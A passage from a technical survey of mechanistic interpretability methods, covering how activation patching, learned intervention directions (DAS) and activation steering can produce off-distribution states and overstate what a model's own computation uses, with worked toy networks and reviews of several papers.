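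The loss of the flip is therefore weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because projection would have removed the flip whether or not a hidden pathway was involved. For example, projection also removes the flip in B₂ + δ, even though that flip does not use u₃. The conclusion is still right for B₁ + δ, but the evidence for it is the activity of u₃ in the patched run.

The test fails because it counts any state in the convex hull as natural. But no input produces the class-A average, so the projected state is off-distribution too.

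Language models have the same problem. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from one day's average to another's, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. On some tasks, unrelated tokens near the midpoint received more probability than any single answer. When they moved the activation along the curve through the averages instead, the probability moved through the answers in order.

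*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose predictions follow a bell curve over numbers. Steering along the line between the average activations for curves centred on 300 and 700 made the predictions too widely spread when they were centred on 500. Every point on such a line is in the convex hull of the natural states. Both experiments therefore show that a weighted average of natural states can produce behaviour unlike the model's own. They don't directly test projection within one class, because they move activations from one answer to another.

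### A change that appears only in some contexts

An off-distribution state may also lead the model to give the expected answer in every test but a different one in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Formally, the change lies in the behavioural null space for the tested contexts but not for all contexts.

To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the network. The three classes now have separate scores:

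A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

The network outputs the letter with the highest score, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. For B₁ + δ, where u₃ is 0.5, the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. The tie rule makes the answer A when c is at most 0.75, and the answer is C when c is higher.

Natural inputs need a larger c to give C. For them u₃ is zero, so the score for C is c − 1. This score has to exceed 0.25 for A₁, B₁ and B₂, so c has to exceed 1.25. For A₂ the score has to exceed 0.5, so c has to exceed 1.5. Grant and colleagues say that c would not naturally lead to class C below 1, which is correct, but the bound can be raised to 1.25. The patched state and A₁ give different answers when c is above 0.75 and at most 1.25, a range twice as wide as the bound of 1 implies.

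If a researcher tried the patch with c at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, B₁ + δ would behave just like A₁. With c at 1, B₁ + δ would give C, while A₁ would still give A. The hidden units of B₂ + δ match those of A₁, so both states change to C at c = 1.25.

Testing more values of c doesn't by itself rule out a dormant change. Suppose we change the −1 in the score for C to some other constant, and multiply u₃ in that score by a weight w. The range of disagreement then has width 0.5w, and the constant determines where it lies. For any finite list of tested values, we can choose the constant and w so that the whole range falls between neighbouring values on the list. The network then passes every test but still has a dormant change. A longer list only limits how wide the range can be, unless the researcher knows something else about the network, such as how quickly its scores can vary.

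A language model's contexts are sequences of tokens, so there are finitely many up to a given length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and Grant and colleagues accept that nobody can check all contexts in practice.

In the small network we could find the range by solving an inequality for every c at once, without any tests. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something comparable for small image classifiers, using software that proves a property for every point in a continuous region. They first found circuits in the usual way, by checking on sampled images that the circuit's output stayed close to the full network's. They then checked whether the outputs stayed close for every image within a small distance of the samples. Depending on the dataset, they did for only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits.

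The values used for ablation had the same weakness. Hadad and colleagues chose circuits with zero or mean ablation, then let the excluded components take any value that inputs in the region could produce. Between 33.3 and 63.3 per cent of the circuits still matched the network. Circuits chosen with the proof software were similar in size and were guaranteed by the method to match. But proving that a circuit held for nearby images took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the standard search, and such software can't yet handle the largest models. A proof also covers only the region that the researcher specified, so it would miss a dormant change outside that region.

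### Harm relative to the claim

In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The flip of B₁ + δ is good evidence that the network has a pathway from that layer to the answer A, but it is no evidence that the network uses this pathway on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues argue that no list of harmless divergences could hold for every claim, because rewording a claim to permit some divergence changes which divergences belong on the list. In the example, the state B₂ + δ is harmless to the claim that u₁ can identify class A but harmful to a claim about which values drive u₁. The dormant change in B₁ + δ matters even when the only goal is control, if the patch has to work when c is 1.

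This is a problem for tools that attach a fixed label to each intervention. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score the responses of other models. The library compares a patched activation with a sample of normal ones and flags it if it is more than two standard deviations from their average, allowing for correlations. It labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score, and harmless otherwise. If it flagged B₂ + δ, it would label that state pernicious because the effect is large, even though the effect comes from a unit the model normally uses. A change with no effect in the tested context would be labeled harmless even if it was dormant.

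Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much divergence outside the null space an intervention introduces, and test whether its effect depends on the context. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, follows both recommendations in a study of models made by adding the weight changes from separate training runs. The intervention removes the part of an activation that is not the sum of the separate effects. Zhu reports that this moves the activation by 1.5 to 3.6 per cent of its length at an early layer and by 5.3 to 14.3 per cent at a late one, which is at most 0.6 of the usual variation between prompts. Zhu also repeats the intervention at five depths, on three sets of prompts and with two pairs of tasks, and finds that the effects follow a consistent pattern.

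Zhu acknowledges that unchanged behaviour can't rule out dormant changes, and offers the distances as further evidence that the states remain within the model's normal variation. But a small distance doesn't establish this. B₁ + δ is 0.5 from the segment between A₁ and A₂, about a third of the distance between those two states, and it still activates the hidden unit. The direction of the change is what matters, and class-A states never vary in that direction.

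Intervening at a second location can test whether an effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied steering, patching and noise to Gemma 3 at the token position that seemed to carry its confidence in an answer. The same interventions at the next position moved the activations by a similar amount but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so general disruption is an unlikely cause. The comparison doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that starts only from the first position.

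Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions that connect an intervention's result to a causal claim. One assumption behind activation patching, which they call pathway exclusivity, is that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. They found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten interpretability papers they examined. An audit of thirty papers also found none, but it is weaker evidence because the people who classified the papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. Lin and Liu propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

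For δ, pathway exclusivity holds when the patch is applied to B₂ and fails when it is applied to B₁. A report that met these standards would give the success rate as two out of two. It would also state that one of the flips depends on a unit no natural input activates, and that this flip gives class A only when c is at most 0.75.

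## Learned interventions that work by a route the model does not use

The patch δ in the previous section was just the difference between two averages, yet it activated a hidden pathway in one of its two flips. DAS carries a greater risk of this because it optimizes its direction for the effect on the output. If a hidden pathway gives the desired output, the training objective does not penalize using it.

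### How one direction can combine two unrelated parts

Patching along a direction a of length one adds [(h_source − h_base) · a] a to the base activation. This can change the output only if the two inputs have different values along a, since otherwise the added term is zero. The later computation must also respond to movement along a. A direction that the network uses to carry the information meets both conditions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated parts. It can combine a disconnected part, which varies between inputs but never affects the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

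Let p be a disconnected direction and q a dormant one, both of length one and at right angles. Suppose that the source and the base differ by D along p and not at all along q. For a = (p + q)/√2, the bracket is D/√2, and the patch adds

(D/2)p + (D/2)q

The first term has no effect. The second moves the activation along q, which no ordinary input does. Patching along p or q alone would leave the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mix of the two directions gives the largest movement along q, so training that rewards a strong effect should favour that mix.

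### A network that copies its input

Their example is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ is disconnected because its output weight is zero, and h₂ is dormant because it is zero for every input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, a successful patch gives 5. Copying h₃ produces the state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives the correct output. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), so this patch adds (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. However, h₃ still holds the base's 1, and the other 4 comes from h₂.

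As with δ, neither the success rate nor the distance from the natural states identifies the misleading patch. Both directions always give the right output. The state (3, 2, 1) is about 2.4 from the line of natural states (t, 0, t). The state (1, 0, 5) is farther away, at about 2.8, but its divergence is harmless because the mismatch is in h₁.

To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into a disconnected part, which lies in the null space of the next weights, and a row-space part, which is the remainder. They then patch along the row-space part alone. If the effect disappears, the original patch depended on variation that the next weights discard.

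### The order of two names in GPT-2

They applied this test to GPT-2 small on IOI, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions the repeated name occupies. Heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but the earlier work found that it contributes little.

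Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction for name order in that block's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each test pair used the same names in opposite orders. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training data. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100 per cent, the two names' logits are equal on average. The last column gives the share of answers that the patch flipped.

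| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward block: row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

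Copying the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying only one direction of it removed almost half of the model's preference. Removing the null-space part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. In ordinary runs the block wrote very little to the direction that the later heads read for name order, but after the patch it wrote strongly to that direction, which confirmed that the route had changed.

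The residual stream gave a different result. Every direction in it is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues tested only what the three main heads that read the signal could detect. Removing the part of the learned direction that those heads cannot read made little difference. The learned direction was also similar to one computed without DAS, from how the heads' attention responds to small changes in the activation (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1 means identical). They conclude that the learned direction is largely faithful to the model's own computation. Everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through the residual stream, whereas a signal can bypass the feed-forward block.

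They also trained DAS on a version of the block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. The direction they found this way lowered the logit difference even more than the direction found in the trained block. A block with random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so the intervention's success depended on where the block is in the model.

This fits their argument that such directions should be common. The hidden layer of a feed-forward block is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so its output weights have a large null space. Information in the residual stream usually remains readable in the hidden activations, including their null-space part. The output weights can also write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction can always reproduce the signal that later components read. Any feed-forward block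 between two communicating components should therefore contain a direction that seems to carry their signal.

### Changing a recalled fact

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They formed 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly, covering eight relations. A pair might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". For each pair, they trained a direction in a feed-forward block at the last token of the subject, so that patching it would make the model give the other fact's answer.

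Patching along the learned directions very often changed the answer, but patching only their row-space part did not. Copying the block's whole activation barely changed the logit difference. The null-space part had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the difference between the two subjects' activations, compared with about 0.4 for the row-space part. As in the toy network, most of the variation came from the part that the next weights discard.

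ROME is a method that overwrites a fact by making a small change to one block's output weights. Earlier work had found that it succeeds even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and the same geometry may explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention along a single direction closely approximates ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Without its null-space part, this intervention almost never changed the fact. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route. This is acceptable if the goal is to change the model, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

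### Illusion or distributed representation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that the intuitively right direction in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), fails the null-space test. Patching along this direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with only its row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises it to 1.8, so 80 per cent of the effect disappears.

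This figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line this part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one and gives an output of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss.

Even so, the objection holds for the toy network, because neither version of the test identifies the wrong direction. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the right direction's 1.8. With rescaling, both directions give 5. The network has only one output, so its row space is a line, and every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling. The block in GPT-2 has a 768-dimensional row space, so the rescaled test can separate directions there. But a failure still needs support from other evidence, since natural variation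 usually extends into the null space and a faithful direction may too.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question whether the IOI direction worked at all. It flipped 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that solves about 91 per cent of the prompts, whereas DAS had reached around 85 per cent in earlier work on another model. They reproduced both results, flipping about 4 per cent of answers in the block and 70 per cent in the residual stream, and regard the first as a failure to find structure. They add that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. For example, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

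That example is far from GPT-2's behaviour on the task, where the logit difference averages about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7 per cent fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that one component seldom determines an answer alone, and that three with effects of this size would flip it. The low accuracy is a good reason to doubt that the block encodes name order, which both sides already doubt, but it doesn't show that the patch had no effect.

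The reply is stronger on factual recall, where Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return one particular answer, and many directions could probably do that without representing anything general. The IOI experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences were new.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a representation. Wu and colleagues rotate the toy network's axes so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of them. The network then computes x − x + x, where one path carries the input, a second cancels it and a third carries it again. Described this way, patching the first path acts on a real copy of the input, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. They would regard well-supported cases as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

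Makelov and colleagues had conceded in their original paper that a rotation makes the two descriptions of the toy network equivalent. They accept that the block in GPT-2 might contain two signals about name order that cancel, but they think this is unlikely because the effect appears even with random weights, strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the same reasoning would imply that nearly every block between two communicating components has a role in the task. They also argue that a rotation that made the direction look natural would have to mix the block's hidden values with the residual stream, even though heads and feed-forward blocks seem to do different work.

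*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a shorter conference version, keeps the term "illusion" but reports that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both this paper and the reply. The paper recommends running DAS in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and using more than the final output to check its results.

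Both sides can be right because they make different claims. The direction in the block can be used to control the model, since the network can turn a difference in name order into a change of answer by that route. But on ordinary inputs the block's output barely carries the signal, either because nothing writes it or because two contributions cancel, so the intervention doesn't establish how the unmodified model computes its answer.

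### More freedom in the search

DAS can only rotate an activation and swap some of the rotated coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if any function can replace the rotation, a successful match between a network and an algorithm is uninformative. In the paper's experiments, non-linear functions reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent in networks with random weights.

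Requiring a linear function removes this problem but would miss any information that the network stores non-linearly, which is the dilemma in the title. The paper also found that the function needed for perfect accuracy becomes simpler as training proceeds, so the complexity of a successful function may be informative. However, even a linear search over a single direction is flexible enough to exaggerate an effect.

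### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the IOI results, intervening on the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, while copying the whole state lowered it by 123.6 per cent. It is puzzling that the direction alone had the larger effect, since the whole state includes it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain when this happens and find that the training objective is largely responsible.

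Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's rate of change for each activation value. To first order, which means treating the later computation as linear over the range of the patch, the effects are

patching along a: (w · a)(a · Δ)

patching the whole state: w · Δ

For any complete set of orthogonal directions, the separate effects add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction's effect can exceed that of the whole only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

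In the toy network these formulas are exact. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), patching the whole state raises the output by 4. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 4, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and (0, 0, 1) contributes 4. These three contributions form the sum x − x + x from the reply, with x = 4.

None of these three exceeds the whole, but another direction does. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

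½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. Here the formula gives about 8.3, so the output becomes 9.3 when the source's own output is 5. The patched state is about (3.0, 2.5, 4.3), in which h₂ is again active although no input activates it. The remaining directions would bring h₂ back to zero, and this is why they have a negative effect. They need not form a separate mechanism that opposes the first.

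Whether DAS approaches this maximum depends on its training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, falls as the probability of the desired token approaches one. Unless the model is already nearly certain of that token, a larger effect therefore lowers the loss, even when the effect exceeds the one the source input would produce. Squared error from a target effect penalises effects that are too large as well as those that are too small.

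### The same search with a different objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the readout, the state at the last position after the last layer. Copying this state reproduces the source's output exactly, so the correct effect, which they call T, is known.

When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When training started from the same initial directions but used a squared error aimed at T, the median effect was within 3.0 per cent of T, so changing only the objective removed nearly all of the excess.

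Overfitting alone does not explain the excess. On test prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts such as the language spoken in a city, the excess remained in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could exceed T. It also appeared in all 84 subject–verb agreement cases, where only the subject's number changed. In the three model families with several sizes, the ratio of DAS's effect to T was 16 to 29 per cent higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

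For tasks with two possible answers, the researchers could predict the maximum before training from the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on. The maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ)T. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a maximum of about 3.3T. At that angle, most of the difference between the two inputs' final states has no effect on the choice between the answers, and a tilted direction can use it as in the toy network.

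Earlier in the network, patching the whole state at one position reproduces only part of T, so a learned intervention should be compared with the effect of that patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison in six models with up to one billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

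In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to judge a film review containing "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction at the same place moved it by 0.86 T. The researchers then repeated the patch with all later attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the others, held at their values from the base run, and the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T. Much of its original effect had come from making the last position attend more to the verb.

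The same was true more widely. Holding attention fixed removed three quarters of the learned patch's summed effect at the 4,300 locations, but only a tenth of the effect of whole-state patching across all locations. The learned patch does not have to be large to do this, because it never moves an activation further than the whole-state patch does.

At these earlier locations, a squared error aimed at T still gave a median excess of 0.09 T, close to the 0.11 T of cross-entropy, because T exceeded what most locations produce. When the researchers instead aimed the squared error at the effect of whole-state patching at each location, the learned effects stayed close to it. The difference between class averages, which involves no training on the output, also had effects close to those of whole-state patching on most tasks.

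### CausalGym's ranking again

These results change how we should read the CausalGym comparison in the first section, where DAS directions had much larger effects than linear probe directions. CausalGym also scored whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz used as the reference. DAS's median score was 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching's for every model size.

They also found a bug in the released code that swaps the token positions of the base and the source, affecting 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS exceeded whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After the researchers corrected the code, the probes and the difference of averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on the affected tasks. The bug therefore probably explains part of the published gap between DAS and the probes,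 but not DAS's lead, because DAS still scored highest on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they reran.

CausalGym's correction for arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs supports the same conclusion. On the median task, DAS had a higher corrected score than whole-state patching in only the two smallest of nine models, so DAS's lead in the original ranking is poor evidence that it locates a grammatical feature better.

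Interchange intervention accuracy can be inflated too. At 8,800 of the earlier locations where DAS had the larger effect, DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching, with a median of 0.33 versus 0.16. When both methods get every pair right, accuracy does not show the difference between them.

### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for any learned direction:

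1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, whichever gives more.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect. If it is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as further evidence about the location.
3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the location.

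They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. At each location this takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

For GPT-2's feed-forward block, the published averages lead to the third step, because the learned direction had an effect of 46.7 per cent and the whole activation had an effect of −8 per cent. The residual-stream direction has a ratio of about 1.14, but Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that it was largely faithful, so a ratio above one doesn't mean that a direction is wrong. A wrong direction can also have a ratio of one. In the toy network, the patch through h₂ has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so it would pass the check.

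Whole-state patching is an imperfect reference too, because it can create an unnatural mixture of states. In Pythia-410m, copying two words' states in a sentiment task moved the output by about 120 per cent of T. The check also covers only effects on the output, so to find which computation produced them, researchers have to examine the steps after the patch or try DAS on models with planted pathways. They can also add training penalties that keep the patched states close to natural ones.

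## Steering strength and the states that prompts can produce

Unlike patching, steering can move an activation as far as the researcher likes. Steering usually has little effect when the strength α is low, then produces the intended effect as α grows, and then incoherent text.

### From a slight push to a fixed output

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this progression for a simplified model in which each context has one activation and a single matrix turns it into logits. The steering vector is the average activation on contexts that express a concept minus the average on contexts that don't. M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. Steering with strength α multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up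 to one.

A token therefore gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, so most tokens that gain probability lose it again as α increases further. Suppose we steer towards joy and only three tokens can come next: *the* with M = 0, *happy* with M = 1 and *ecstatic* with M = 2.

| α | *the* | *happy* | *ecstatic* |
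|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | <0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The combined probability of the two joyful tokens rises along an S-shaped curve from 0.10 to almost 1, but by α = 5 the model outputs little except *ecstatic*.

Steering also raises the model's average loss on ordinary text. For small α, the increase is ½α² times the average variance of M, so doubling α quadruples the increase, while the shift in log-odds between two tokens only doubles.

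A real transformer rescales the residual stream before each block and before the unembedding, so what the later blocks add stays bounded as the scaled steering vector αv grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, if the steering vector is added at every position, the logits approach those produced by the rescaled vector alone, so at very large strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt.

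They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. As the steering strength α increased, most concept-related tokens became more likely and then less likely. The loss on ordinary text was lowest around α = 0, rose in both directions, and levelled off at large strengths. At α = 200, steering towards joy made tokens such as *happiness*, *ecstatic* and *laughter* the most likely. The share of completions that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-curve. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely token at some strengths, and the completions degenerated.

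### Validity decay

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain the curve geometrically. They assume that the activations for inputs a model handles well lie near a low-dimensional region, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. They call this loss of reliability validity decay. For a positive steering strength m, they model the remaining validity as

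D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region again, L sets how far it can move before validity falls, and p sets how steeply validity falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants.

To measure the effect, they use pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them and not some other text. Their formulas are

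preference = (am + b)D(m) + c

utility = kD(m) + e

where a, b, c, k and e are constants. While D is close to 1, preference grows in a straight line. For very large m, the term amD(m) grows or shrinks like m^(1−2p). Preference then levels off if p is ½, and falls back towards c if p is larger.

Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. For steering vectors, the curves explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variation in preference and 97 to 99 per cent in utility. Scaled changes to the weights gave similar curves.

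The fits are good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for its cause. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, and Xu and colleagues infer the loss of validity from the model's answers without measuring how far the activations are from the natural region. They assume that validity falls as the strength moves away from zero, but the formula puts the highest validity at m₊, so it matches their assumption only if m₊ is close to zero.

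The results of Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest another explanation for part of the curve. Rescaling alone makes the logits level off at large steering strengths. In their simplified model, the loss rises even though the matrix applied to the activation works equally well for every activation. Some incoherent text may therefore come from amplifying a direction that later layers process normally, so incoherence alone doesn't show that those layers received a state they cannot process.

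### How far researchers have scaled features

Grant and colleagues use the figure of fifteen times as an example of a probably unnatural intervention, citing *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes in detail one case of overshoot in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The researchers gave the model prompts asking for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese, suppressed the features for antonyms, and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English synonym prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language, but the inserted features had to be six times as active as they were on that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call this an "unnatural strength" and report that the effect began at about four times.

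They don't say why this swap needed so much strength, but they suggest a possible reason when discussing another experiment. The model named *Sacramento* as the capital of the state containing Dallas when they replaced its features for Texas with those for California. Replacements that were not US states needed larger injections, perhaps because their features fitted less naturally into the computation already under way. Another possible reason is that the features only approximate the model's activations. A swap then leaves out part of the natural difference between two prompts, and extra strength may compensate for this.

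The synonym result is good evidence that these features can control the task in three languages. It is weaker evidence about how the unmodified model does the task, because inserting the features at their natural strength did not change the answer.

Multiples from different papers are not directly comparable. Lindsey and colleagues use multiples of a feature's activation on another prompt, whereas an earlier Anthropic demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet used multiples of the feature's maximum activation. In that demonstration, setting a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum changed the model's directions to a nearby grocery store from walking to walking across a bridge.

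Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. In their setup, a coefficient of c adds c times the feature's own output, so zero changes nothing. A coefficient of 2 on a coffee feature changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Steering with a sadness feature required a coefficient of 10, and a feature for hypothetical statements required 15. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

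*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) reports a "sweet spot" of steering strengths between −5 and 5 that did not significantly reduce the model's capabilities. Ronge and colleagues object that this test doesn't show whether the features had their intended effect. A feature that does nothing at any strength would also pass it.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured both the effects of steering and the damage it caused, with strengths set as multiples of each feature's maximum activation. For features chosen by one of the paper's scores, adding the maximum changed the first token of the answer in 5 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the group of features. Adding five times the maximum changed it in 30 to 68 per cent, but the breakdown rate rose to between 65 and 74 per cent.

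### Inputs on which the same vector fails or reverses

Averages over many prompts can hide large differences in how steering affects each one. In *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, the average effect on a dataset of questions about gun rights grew smoothly with the steering strength, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the questions. Inserting features is also unreliable on individual inputs. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a planned rhyme word into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

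Some reversals happen without any abnormal computation. A second prompt might already lean towards joy, so that its unsteered probabilities are those in the table's row for α = 1. Steering with α = 3 raises *happy* from 0.09 to 0.27 on the original prompt, but lowers it from 0.20 to 0.14 on the second, where *ecstatic* overtakes it at a lower strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the strength to the prompt. This overtaking explains reversals for single tokens but not for a whole concept, which always gains probability in their simplified model.

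The vector may also be a poor summary of the examples used to compute it. Suppose half of the training pairs differ by (1, 2) and half by (1, −2). The average difference is (1, 0), which doesn't match any pair, and adding it moves an activation to a point between the two groups of positive examples.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives evidence for this explanation from Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions and the vector separated the positive and negative examples well. Vectors from seven types of training prompt pointed in different directions but performed similarly, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when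 a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the average difference by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, which they defined as how fast the average preference rises with steering strength. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction. Researchers can thus use the ratio to predict when a dataset will give a poor vector. But they can't use it to identify the inputs on which steering will reverse, because it is a property of the whole dataset.

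### A proof that no prompt matches exactly

Even a vector that works on every input may put the model into states that no prompt produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely does this. The title refers to the function from prompts to activations, which would be surjective if it reached every point in the activation space.

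The proof treats activations as exact real numbers. It assumes that the feed-forward blocks use functions such as GELU, which have a convergent power series around every point, and that training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of steps. It builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under these conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different activations, where "almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random initial weights.

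Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation on one prompt and the ordinary activation on another. As a function of the weights, g also has a convergent power series around every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of probability zero. Finding one choice of weights for which g is not zero therefore shows that the two activations almost surely differ. Since there are only countably many prompts, the probability that the activations match for any of them is also zero.

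Mishra and colleagues prove three versions:

- **Random vectors.** The vector is drawn independently of the weights. If it is zero, g is the distance between two unsteered activations, which the earlier result shows is not zero everywhere.
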